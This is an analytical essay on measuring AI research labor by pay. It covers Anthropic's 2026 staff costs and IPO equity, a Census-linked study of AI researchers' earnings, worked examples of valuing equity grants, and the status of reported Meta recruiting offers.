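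Anthropic also matches its employees' charitable donations, which added a non-cash charge of $1.96 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a passage from the prospectus that lists this charge as one of two main causes of the quarter's operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, lists it separately from stock-based pay. Because the money goes to charities, it is reasonable to leave the charge out of estimates of pay, although employees who planned to give anyway may value the match when they choose an employer.

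| Measure of Anthropic's staff cost | Third quarter of 2026 | Yearly rate per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost, staff on September 30 | $1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 | $1.28 million |
| Full cost, estimated average staff | $1.7 billion ÷ 4,700 | $1.45 million |
| Cost without equity | $0.63 billion ÷ 5,300 | $0.48 million |
| Full cost plus matched donations | $3.66 billion ÷ 5,300 | $2.76 million |

These figures exclude restricted stock units (promises of shares, usually conditional on staying at the company) whose cost Anthropic had not yet recorded. That unrecorded cost was $32.3 billion on September 30, or about $6.1 million per employee. The average therefore depends heavily on how accountants spread the cost of equity over time.

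### Researchers and recruiters in one total

Suppose the toy lab, whose 100 researchers earn an average of $1.9 million, also employs 100 people in sales, legal work and operations at $400,000 each. Its accounts would show $230 million for 200 people, an average of $1.15 million. That average is 39 percent below the researchers' average pay, while the $230 million total is 21 percent above the research payroll. If the lab then hired another 100 non-research staff at the same $400,000, the average would fall to $900,000 even though researchers' pay hadn't changed.

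To recover the average pay of researchers, one needs two more numbers:

$$p_R = \frac{\bar{p} - (1-s)\,p_O}{s}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the company-wide average, $s$ is the share of staff who do research, and $p_O$ is the average pay of everyone else. Anthropic's average is $1.28 million. If its other staff cost $600,000 each and half the employees do research, the researchers cost an average of $2.0 million. If only 30 percent do research, the figure is $2.9 million. Anthropic's visa filings include many recruiters and finance staff, which suggests that the non-research group is not small. The mix may also be shifting toward sales and support staff, who are needed to serve new customers, since Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

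Counting only research staff would still require deciding which engineers to include. An engineer who keeps a training cluster running may contribute as much to research as someone who designs experiments, while another with the same title may work on billing software. Accounts that separated staff cost and headcount by function would help only if labs classified engineers in the same way.

### OpenAI's average and the comparison between labs

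OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across about 4,000 employees, which implies a total of about $6 billion. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, takes the average from the Wall Street Journal. Fore also puts stock-based compensation at 46.2 percent of revenue, which would make revenue about $13 billion. The comparable average at Google before it went public was about $250,000, adjusted for inflation.

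OpenAI's $1.5 million covers only equity, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's $1.28 million, which includes salaries. Anthropic's equity alone was about $810,000 per employee, annualized, in the third quarter of 2026, a little over half of OpenAI's figure. That gap could exist even if the two research staffs were equally good, because the figures come from different years, researchers may make up a different share of each company's employees, and each company's equity expense depends on its valuation and grants.

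Pay can also be far from typical for a person's role. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earned $76,001 in 2024 and owns no equity in the company. Weighting people by pay would count him as 0.08 of a researcher who earns $1 million. Altman is not a researcher, but this method would also undercount any scientist who accepts low pay for reasons unrelated to their work.

### The spread behind an average

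A lab's accounts could not show that some researchers are worth more than others, even if the lab employed only researchers. The toy lab, which pays 90 researchers $1 million each and ten $10 million each, would have the same staff cost and headcount if it paid all 100 of them $1.9 million.

OpenAI's early tax filings are unusual in showing what individual researchers earned, because US nonprofits must name their best-paid employees. In 2016 OpenAI spent about $7 million on pay and benefits for 52 people, an average of roughly $135,000. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, earned about $1.9 million, more than a quarter of the total. Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March, earned more than $800,000. By contrast, DeepMind's UK accounts for 2016 give a total of about $138 million for some 400 staff, or $345,000 each. That average doesn't show whether any DeepMind researcher earned as much as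 Sutskever.

### When the staff bill grows faster than the staff

Anthropic's accounts show why it is hard to compare years. Personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier. If the staff grew steadily, headcount rose only about 2.7-fold, so the cost per employee more than doubled. That headcount growth is within the range of two- to threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading labs.

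According to EconoTimes, Anthropic linked $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase to stock-based compensation and $510 million to cash compensation, and attributed both to headcount growth. Treating the whole staff bill as a quantity of labor would imply that Anthropic had 5.9 times as much labor as a year before. Some of the rise in cost per employee could come from hiring better people, but it is hard to believe that the average employee became twice as good in a year.

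Revenue is not an easy way to check whether pay equals the value of what people produce, because it reflects chips and customers as well as staff. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, while 杨 estimates $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google. Anthropic's personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 and only 15 percent of it in the first nine months of 2026. If pay equals the value of what people produce, that value must include sales the company expects in later years, which do not appear in its current accounts.

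Payroll also leaves out research done by AI. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) notes that the prospectus compares Anthropic's personnel expense, excluding stock compensation, with the company's own use of Claude. Valued at list prices, that use first exceeded the monthly personnel expense in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. List prices differ from Anthropic's computing costs, and much of the use may have nothing to do with research. Even so, payroll may measure a shrinking share of the work that goes into new models.

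### Linking papers to earnings

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) uses data on individual earnings, which company accounts lack. It links Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific papers, to a Census Bureau file that shows each worker's employer and earnings in each quarter. The file draws on the earnings reports that employers submit to states for unemployment insurance, and it covers more than 95 percent of private-sector jobs in the United States.

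A paper gives an author's name and institution but no date of birth or home address, so the researchers could not look authors up directly in Census records. They searched the records for people with the right name within 50 miles of the institution, and separately matched the institution to an employer. They then looked for a candidate who had worked for that employer within two years of publication. They matched 63 percent of paper-author pairs, and 81 percent of papers had at least one matched author. The match rate was stable over the period, which makes it less likely that changes in coverage created the trends in pay. The method can miss people who live far from their listed institution, and it works less well for the 16 percent of authors whose first or last name is a single letter.

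Anyone who published more papers in an AI field than in any other counts as an AI researcher. The seven AI fields include machine learning, computer vision, mathematical optimization and data science. "Industry" covers all employers except colleges, universities and certain training schools, so a statistician at a hospital could count as an industry AI researcher. The definition excludes engineers who have never published a paper, however gifted, which is a serious gap for labs that publish little.

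The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Their pay rose fastest at the top, as the table shows in 2015 dollars.

| Point in the pay distribution | 2001 | 2021 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1 percent | $595,000 | $1.94 million | 3.3 |
| Industry, top 10 percent | $236,300 | $517,300 | 2.2 |
| Academia, top 1 percent | $301,000 | $392,000 | 1.3 |
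| Academia, top 10 percent | $183,500 | $185,700 | 1.0 |

These figures mark where each top group begins, not the average within it. To protect privacy, Akcigit and colleagues calculated each cutoff by averaging the earnings of the 11 people closest to it. Most people in the top 1 percent therefore earned more than $1.94 million in 2021, but the data do not show how much more.

The pay gap between the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry and in academia grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. That is an increase of about 400 percent, compared with 75 percent among scientists in all fields, so a general rise in top salaries explains only part of it. Akcigit and colleagues connect the surge to AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In their account, the success of deep learning raised the expected value of frontier research, and companies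 competed for the few people who could do it.

In 2001, a researcher at the 99th percentile of pay in industry earned 2.5 times as much as one at the 90th percentile, and by 2021 the ratio was 3.8. New methods and larger computers could have caused this by raising the value of the same difference in ability, without the best researchers becoming more able. Pay weights might then correctly measure contribution in each year but be a poor guide to changes in talent. Seniority does not seem to explain the rise in the ratio, because the median age of the top tenth of earners in industry fell from 44 to 41.

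The economists calculated the study's averages by averaging the logarithms of earnings and converting the result back into dollars. This gives a geometric mean, which very high pay influences less than it does an ordinary average. In the toy lab, the geometric mean is $1.26 million, while the ordinary average is $1.9 million. Multiplying the study's averages by the number of researchers would therefore understate payroll.

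By this measure, women in industry earned an average of $113,000 in 2011–2021, and men earned $158,000. Weighting headcount by pay would therefore count the average woman as 0.72 of the average man. These averages do not adjust for age or type of job, so they do not measure discrimination, but they are not evidence of a difference in research ability. Any bias in how employers set pay would also bias the weights.

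Changes in the mix of people affect these averages too. The average for AI researchers in academia fell by 22 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues think this probably reflects a growing share of doctoral students and adjunct teachers, not pay cuts for professors.

### What happens after a move to industry

If pay reflected only ability, it would hardly change when the same person moved to a new employer. To see what does change, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with others who moved between academic jobs. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison is fairer than one with people who stayed. The economists compared movers of the same age and field in the same year, using moves between 2004 and 2018. They left out the year just before each move, when people may work less because they are looking for a job.

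Three years later, those who had gone to industry earned 63 percent more than the academic movers. The equivalent premium for scientists in all fields was 23 percent. The chance that an AI researcher published at least one paper in a year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65 percent, and the number of papers fell by about 65 percent. The chance of getting a patent rose by 6 percentage points, from 4 percent, and the number of patents rose by 530 percent.

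The rise in patents is small in absolute terms. Before the move, these researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the estimates amount to about 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from roughly a doubling to an 18-fold increase.

The earnings premium is more precise, but its cause is uncertain. Researchers may produce more at companies with better data and more computers, and their higher pay would then reflect a higher marginal product. Universities may also be able to pay less because they offer more freedom to choose projects and publish. Career stage probably plays a part too. Before moving, those who went to industry earned on average about 37 percent less than those who moved within academia, so the 63 percent gain brought them roughly level. Some may have been postdoctoral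 researchers whose pay would have risen sharply in their first permanent job.

For any of these reasons, a difference in pay between employers may reflect a better-paid job rather than a better researcher. Publication counts would not correct this error. Researchers who move to industry are paid more but publish less, so the two measures would imply opposite changes in their ability. Companies also decide what their staff may publish and what to patent, so neither paper counts nor patent counts reliably measure contribution inside a lab.

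### Why the Census data stop short of today's labs

The earnings data end before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and well before the 2025 bidding for researchers, when Meta recruited one with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. They include equity only once it becomes wage income, for example when an employee exercises stock options. They omit unexercised options and capital gains, so they understate pay most for people with a lot of equity they have not yet turned into income.

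The data also cannot show the spread of pay within one lab. The study counted about 22,500 AI researchers in industry around 2020, so the top 1 percent was about 225 people nationwide. The Census Bureau prohibits statistics on very small groups, which rules out separate figures for a lab's ten best-paid scientists. The $1.94 million mark reflects pay across hospitals, banks and technology companies together, so it could overstate or understate the spread among researchers who share an employer.

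The study also assigns some research labor to the wrong sector. In 2017–2021, 11.5 percent of AI researchers whose main job was in academia also held a job outside it, up from 9.9 percent in the years before. The study counts a professor who spends a day a week at an outside lab as academic, and it omits the income from that lab if the professor is paid as a contractor.

The top tenth of AI researchers in industry earned at least about $590,000 in 2021 prices. Anthropic's average employee cost more than twice that in 2026, even with recruiters and finance staff in the average. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures wages that researchers received and the second measures an employer's cost, including equity that staff may not yet own. Anthropic may hire mainly from the top of the field, or the market rate may have doubled for everyone since 2021, and the two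 figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Newer Census data follow the same people from year to year and include some equity, so they could provide a better price index for research labor than visa filings do. Economists could track the pay of researchers who stay in the same kind of job, after adjusting for the raises that normally come with experience.

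## What is an equity grant worth?

Equity is the hardest part of pay to express as a yearly figure. An award can be worth several times as much when the employee can sell it as when the lab granted it. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, so joining a few months earlier made a large difference to the value of a grant.

### Options, stock units and profit participation units

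A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. If the exercise price is $100 and the share rises to $300, the employee can buy it for $100 and sell it for $300. If the share never rises above $100, the option pays nothing.

Restricted stock units, the promised shares listed in Anthropic's accounts, cost the employee nothing. A unit is worth $300 when the share price is $300, and it keeps some value unless the shares become worthless. Start-ups often begin with options and switch to restricted stock units as their shares become expensive, because a new option pays only if the price rises further.

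For years, OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, which were claims on the future profits of its for-profit arm, instead of shares. OpenAI was losing money, so in practice employees turned the units into cash by selling them to investors in sales the company organized. OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

Press reports often don't make these differences clear. CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* describes OpenAI's recent awards as stock options, while TechSpot calls them stock-based compensation, which could mean any kind of equity. The kind of equity matters for pay weights because an option's value rises and falls by a larger percentage than the share price.

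Before Anthropic went public, its staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). The company also planned to give Class E stock to employees other than its founders (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). These shares carry limited voting rights and no economic rights, so an estimate of pay should ignore them.

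### Vesting, and awards that wait for a public offering

An award vests when the employee has met its conditions and owns it outright. Most awards vest in instalments over about four years. Many companies also set a minimum period, called a cliff, before the first instalment vests. OpenAI had a six-month cliff but dropped it, according to TechSpot, so a researcher who leaves after four months may now keep some equity.

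Stock units are taxed as wages when they vest, but an employee of a private company may have no way to sell shares to pay the tax. Many private companies therefore let units vest only once the employee has worked long enough and the company has gone public or been sold.

The second condition also delays the expense, because under US accounting rules a company cannot treat an offering as probable until it happens. The company records no cost for these units before the offering, then records all at once the cost for the work employees have already done toward earning them.

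Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of such units in four yearly instalments, and the lab goes public at the end of the second year. The accounts show no cost in the first year, $3.17 million in the second, $0.58 million in the third and $0.25 million in the fourth. The cost falls after the second year because the rules treat each instalment as a separate award that the employee earns from the grant date onward, so all four overlap at the start. Measuring labor by this cost would imply that the researcher did no work in the first year and nearly 13 times as much in the second as in the fourth.

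Anthropic's $32.3 billion of unrecorded cost for stock units may include units that depended on its offering, as well as ordinary units that staff have yet to earn. If the first group is large, recorded staff cost will jump in the last quarter of 2026, but little of that increase will reflect work done in that quarter.

### Independent valuations and tender offers

Anthropic's shares had no public market until November 2026. A private company has to price its shares another way, and it often ends up with two prices.

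One estimate of what a private company's shares are worth comes from an independent appraisal. US tax law penalizes employees whose options have an exercise price below the share's fair market value, so private companies hire appraisers to value their common stock. They usually repeat the appraisal at least once a year and after major events such as a funding round. The appraised value tends to be lower than the price investors pay, because investors normally buy preferred stock, which is paid out before common stock if the company is sold or fails, and because common stock is hard to sell.

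Investors set the other price, and employees can sometimes sell at it through a tender offer, in which the company or a group of investors offers to buy their shares at a set price for a limited time. Companies usually limit who can take part and how much each person can sell. Anthropic was planning a tender offer in February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the same as in the funding round it was then negotiating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

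If appraisers value a share at $70 when investors pay $100, a grant of 40,000 shares could be valued at $4 million in the offer letter and $2.8 million in the accounts. A comparison between labs could be off by that $1.2 million per grant if it uses offer letters for one lab and accounts for the other.

### Four values of one award

A hypothetical lab hires a researcher, Ana, and gives her 40,000 ordinary stock units when a share is worth $100. A quarter of them vest at the end of each year. The share price rises to $300 during her first year and then stays there. At the end of that year, the lab holds a tender offer in which she can sell a fifth of her vested shares.

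| Measure of Ana's equity | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-date value of the whole award | 40,000 × $100 | $4 million |
| Expense in the first year | $4 million ÷ 4 | $1 million |
| Value of the units that vest in the first year | 10,000 × $300 | $3 million |
| Cash she can raise in the first year, before tax | 2,000 × $300 | $0.6 million |

The lab records the grant-date value as an expense, spread evenly over the four years in which Ana earns the award. The expense stays at $1 million a year however far the share price rises or falls.

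Pay weights should reflect what the lab expected Ana to contribute. The grant-date value comes closest, because the lab chose it when it hired her. Her $3 million at vesting also depends on everyone else's work at the company and on investors' mood, and the $0.6 million depends mostly on the tender offer's rules.

### The same grant, a year apart

A year after hiring Ana, the lab hires Ben, an equally good researcher. It also gives him a $4 million grant, but at a share price of $300 that is only 13,333 units. Both earn a base salary of $500,000. The table shows a year in which both work at the lab.

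| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share price when hired | $100 | $300 |
| Units granted | 40,000 | 13,333 |
| Grant-date value per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Value of units vesting in the year | $3 million | $1 million |
| Base salary | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total, using grant-date value | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total, using value at vesting | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |

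Over four years, Ana receives shares worth $12 million at vesting and Ben receives shares worth $4 million. A pay-weighted headcount based on these incomes would count Ana as 2.3 researchers like Ben. If the lab had 50 people hired with Ana and 50 hired with Ben, it would appear to have 167 units of labor instead of 100.

The error reverses in the fifth year after Ana joined. Her award has run out by then. Unless the lab gives her another, she earns only her $500,000 salary while Ben still earns $1.5 million, so the same calculation would count her as a third of Ben.

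Changes in share price also distort growth rates. If the share price had stayed at $100, each person hired with Ana would have earned $1.5 million a year. At $300, each earns $3.5 million, so the payroll is 2.3 times as large with the same people doing the same work.

Options would widen the gap between Ana and Ben much further. Suppose an option is worth half the share price on the day of the grant, so that $4 million buys 80,000 options for Ana and 26,667 for Ben. If the share price reaches $330, Ana gains $230 on each option, or $18.4 million, while Ben gains $30 on each, or $0.8 million. Her gain is 23 times his, whereas her stock units would be worth three times his.

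### Anthropic's share price in 2026

The value of an existing Anthropic share rose about 2.4-fold in less than four months, assuming the February funding round raised $20 billion, the low end of what Bloomberg Law expected. The valuation under discussion in February was $350 billion before the new money, so the company would have been worth $370 billion just after the round. In May, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, so it was worth $900 billion just before the round closed. Comparing $350 billion directly with $965 billion suggests that the share value nearly tripled, but only the second figure includes the money raised.

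By November, Anthropic (2026) had priced its public offering at $83 a share. That price was above its planned range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

The $83 offer price is about 41 percent higher than the Series H price after adjusting for a stock split. Forge's *Anthropic stock* gives the Series H price as $589.01 a share. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.6 billion shares in May and 18 billion in November, so Anthropic must have split each share into roughly ten. That makes the Series H price about $59 in today's shares. An analyst who missed the split would record an 86 percent loss.

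The shares then moved sharply. They opened at $111.50 on November 19, according to CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026), and closed that day at $97.17. On November 24 they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). By December 4 they were about 45 percent above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

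The next table applies these prices to two hypothetical $4 million grants of stock units, one from February and one from late May. It assumes a ten-for-one split and that Anthropic used the investors' price to set the number of units.

| Date in 2026 | Share price after the split | February grant | May grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | about $24 | $4.0 million | |
| May 28 | about $59 | $9.7 million | $4.0 million |
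| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $13.7 million | $5.6 million |
| November 19, opening price | $111.50 | $18.4 million | $7.6 million |
| November 24, lowest price | $75.61 | $12.5 million | $5.1 million |
| December 4 | about $120 | $19.9 million | $8.2 million |

The February recruit's grant is worth 2.4 times as much as the May recruit's on every date after May. The November swings therefore do not affect a comparison of the two grants, but they would badly distort a comparison between Anthropic and another lab, or between one month and the next.

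Headline valuations are a poor substitute for the share price. Cameron puts Anthropic's value at $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, below the $1.5 trillion at the offer price, even though the shares had risen by 17 percent. The lower figure implies about 13 billion shares instead of 18 billion, and probably leaves out options and unvested units. Between May and the offering, the valuation rose by 55 percent and the share price by 41 percent, partly because Anthropic was selling new shares.

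### Paper wealth and cash at Anthropic

By Cameron's counts of options and other awards, Anthropic's staff held equity worth about $318 billion at the opening price on November 19 and $214 billion at the low five days later. That $104 billion drop was almost 100 times the equity expense Anthropic recorded for the whole third quarter, but it did not change that expense or the quality of the research staff.

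The gap between accounting cost and later value can be just as large. If each option's exercise price equaled the share's value on the day of the grant, Anthropic's accounting cost for the 1.8 billion options was at most $5.2 billion, because an option to buy a share cannot be worth more than the share. At the offer price, the options were worth about $144 billion.

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts employees' combined wealth at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million each. These awards built up over several years, so treating their value as yearly pay would overstate Anthropic's staff cost about 34-fold. Fore also cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. Some of them may be outstanding researchers, but an average engineer who joined early would also have become rich.

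Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell at most 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35 percent will become eligible for sale after the company publishes its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. An employee whose stock was worth $10 million at the offer price had $13.4 million at the opening price. Selling the permitted 10 percent at that day's close would have raised $1.17 million before tax, and the remaining stock would have been worth $8.2 million at the low on November 24.

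### Why an employee may value a grant differently

A risk-averse researcher will prefer $1 million in cash to shares that are worth $1 million on average but may turn out to be worth nothing. Economists often model this by assuming that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Take a researcher with $1 million in savings and a grant that has an even chance of paying $2 million or nothing. The sure payment *c*, in millions of dollars, that this researcher would accept in its place satisfies

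$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(3) = \ln(1 + c)$$

The solution is $c = \sqrt{3} - 1$, or about $730,000. A researcher with $20 million in savings would want about $976,000 for the same grant. The discount is therefore large for a new graduate and small for someone who is already rich.

An ordinary investor could reduce the risk by selling some shares and buying shares in other companies. Employees at a private lab usually cannot, and if the lab fails, they may lose their jobs and equity at once. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore, in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. A candidate who would happily work there anyway may accept less pay than their research is worth to the lab.

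Other researchers value a grant above its stated amount. A researcher who expects the shares to double may value a $1 million grant at $2 million, and at a private company, taking a job may be the only way to get the shares. Anthropic's February recruits would have been right to expect its shares to rise.

The freedom to leave makes a grant worth more, even to a researcher who isn't especially optimistic about the company. Suppose $1 million of units will vest next year, and by then their value is equally likely to rise to $1.5 million or fall to $500,000. If it falls early enough, the researcher can move to a rival that offers a new $1 million grant. The expected value is then $1.25 million, the average of $1.5 million and $1 million. A lab that wants to keep the researcher may have to top up the old grant, so the grant's true cost to the lab is also higher than its grant-date value.

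These differences matter most when comparing labs. If one lab pays in cash, a rival that pays in risky shares may need to offer a higher stated amount to attract the same person, and weighting researchers by pay would then overstate the quality of the rival's staff. A lab whose recruits expect rapid growth can offer less, so the same method would understate the quality of its staff.

### Three ways to correct for changes in share price

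An analyst with full pay records could use grant-date values, count only cash, or value every unit at one constant share price. We can compare these methods by adding a third researcher, Chloe, who joined on the same day as Ben, has the same salary and received a $40 million grant. In this example, she contributes seven times as much as Ben, so the right weights relative to him are 1 for Ana and 7 for Chloe.

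| Method | Ana's weight | Chloe's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-date value plus salary | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Salary only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Units at a constant $100 plus salary | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Units at their vesting value plus salary | 2.3 | 7.0 |

Grant-date values give the right answer here, but they go out of date. If Ana becomes a far better researcher in her third year, the grant-date value of her original grant won't reflect it. The lab may postpone a new grant because her old one has risen in value, which gives her a reason to stay. The market rate can also change, so that $4 million is enough to hire a leading researcher one year and only an ordinary one the next. Outsiders rarely see individual grants. The nearest public equivalent is the equity expense in a lab's accounts, but it mixes awards from several years and all types of staff, and it jumps when a public offering triggers delayed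 costs.

Counting only cash removes the effect of the share price. This treats Ana and Ben correctly but gives no way to tell Chloe apart from either of them. Like the visa filings, it is also biased against labs that pay mostly in equity.

A constant share price prevents a rising valuation from inflating the payroll of an unchanged staff, but it undercounts later recruits, who receive fewer units for the same money. At a constant $100, Ben counts as only 0.56 of Ana. If a lab started with 100 people like Ana and added 100 like Ben, its measured labor would rise by 56 percent, although its actual labor had doubled.

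The safest comparison within a lab uses grant-date values for people hired within a few weeks of each other, when the share price and market rate were about the same. It could also include longer-serving researchers when they receive a new grant, as long as the lab ignores gains on the old grant when setting the new one's size. Founders are harder to include. Anthropic's seven founders each hold a stake worth about $19.9 billion, according to Fore, and most of that value comes from having started the company.

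## What do the largest offers and retention packages measure?

Since 2025 the press has reported several pay packages for AI researchers worth $100 million or more. Most of the figures come from unnamed sources or from a rival of the company that made the offer, and the researcher who received the largest offer turned it down. These facts weaken the reports as direct evidence that a lab can value one researcher as much as a hundred others.

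In the table below, "confirmed" means that the company or the recipient has acknowledged the claim. "Reported" means that a news outlet published it based on other sources, and "disputed" means that someone involved has denied it.

| Claim | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta offered signing bonuses to OpenAI staff | $100 million each | Disputed |
| Meta offered packages to at least ten OpenAI employees | Up to $300 million over four years | Reported |
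| Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple | More than $200 million over several years | Hiring confirmed, pay reported |
| Meta hired Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | Reported |
| Meta made an offer to Andrew Tulloch, who refused | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Disputed |
| Tulloch later joined Meta | Unknown | Pay undisclosed |
| OpenAI gave staff one-time bonuses in August 2025 | Up to several million dollars each | Reported |
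| OpenAI ended its six-month wait for equity | None | Reported |

### The $100 million offers

Meta began its hiring campaign after its Llama 4 model had a tepid reception. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and personally approached researchers at rival labs. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even more in yearly pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). Altman had a motive to exaggerate. The Decoder (2025) suggests that he may have wanted to disrupt Meta's recruiting by pushing it to offer more.

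*Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, accused Altman of "being dishonest" at a staff meeting that later leaked. Siegler quotes a fuller version of the remarks, in which Bosworth said that Meta was filling a few leadership roles that "command a premium", and that the $100 million was not a signing bonus but "all these different things". This comes close to conceding that a few packages did total about $100 million.

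Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues from its Zurich office, called the figure "fake news" in their case, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025). Beyer knew the terms first-hand, but his denial covers only three people.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, is often cited as a third witness. Asked in July 2025 whether the $100 million figure was real, he answered "I'm pretty sure it's real", according to the transcript in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025). He also said that Anthropic staff had received offers, but he did not say he had seen one for that amount. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) nevertheless writes in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Mann confirmed the offers.

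Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year and some stock that vested immediately, according to The Decoder. If that is right, Altman and Bosworth may have been describing the same offers, because the first year's cash and stock could total $100 million without a signing bonus of that size.

Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Beyer's group announced its move to Meta nine days later, and within days Meta had hired four more OpenAI researchers. An OpenAI engineer called their departure a "huge loss". Employers want to keep their remaining staff, so their public remarks about which employees are best are poor evidence of ability.

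### Pang, Deitke and Tulloch

Pang led the team that built Apple's AI models. Meta confirmed that it hired him, and Bloomberg reported that his pay was over $200 million, mostly in stock, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. Apple didn't try to match the offer, according to TipRanks. The offer was above Apple's pay scale for everyone except its chief executive, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, so Apple may have been keeping to that scale, or it may have thought less of Pang's work than Meta did. About seven months later Pang left for OpenAI, which had been recruiting him aggressively for months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*.

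Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million from Meta and then agreed to $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg, according to Asianet Newsable. The offer doubled although his ability had not, because the first offer was below the most that Meta would pay. The second may have been too. A negotiated salary can fall anywhere between the least the recruit will accept and the most the employer will pay, so two equally good researchers can receive very different salaries if one bargains harder.

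The best-known figure is misleading because it comes from a rejected offer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's first offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Tulloch refused it, joined Meta some months later and left in September 2026. Nobody has disclosed what he accepted, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Kabir merges the two offers, writing that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year. Qué!'s *Zuckerberg paga un fichaje millonario de IA de 1.500 millones* (2026) goes further and states that Meta paid the $1.5 billion.

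Meta called the Journal's description of the first offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". The $1.5 billion figure was based on top bonuses and exceptional stock performance, and Meta said that the size of any package depends on its share price rising, according to TipRanks. A refused offer can still show roughly what the bidder was willing to pay, but that is unclear here without knowing how likely the bonuses and stock were to pay out.

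### How the totals become so large

The reported figure for Pang's pay grew as the story spread. Fortune (2025) first reported tens of millions of dollars a year. Two days later the figure was more than $200 million over several years, or about $50 million a year if the package ran for four. TweakTown's *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* then described the whole amount as a payment for joining. Compared with a researcher paid $1 million a year, Pang counts as 50 researchers if the package ran for four years, and as 200 if the total is mistaken for one year's pay.

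Much of the money in Meta's packages also depends on performance targets and years of service. A hypothetical $200 million package illustrates the effect of these conditions, with amounts in millions of dollars and a constant share price assumed for the ordinary stock. A recruit who leaves after one year has to repay three quarters of the signing bonus.

| Part of the package | Stays four years, target met | Stays four years, target missed | Leaves after one year |
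|---|---|---|---|
| Signing bonus | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Salary | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Ordinary stock | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Bonus for reaching a target | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 30 |
| Per year worked | 50 | 30 | 30 |

If the recruit has a 50% chance of leaving after one year, and those who stay have a 50% chance of meeting the target, the package is worth $95 million on average. The average stay is 2.5 years, so the expected pay is $38 million a year. Calculating pay weights requires the yearly rate, which early departure cuts far less than it cuts the total.

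Some of the money may only replace what the recruit gives up. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation for equity that people forfeited by leaving their employer. Ana and Ben, from the previous section, are equally good researchers, but at the end of Ana's first year she has $9 million in unvested units, while Ben, who has just joined, has $4 million. A rival would have to offer Ana $5 million more because her employer's share price has risen.

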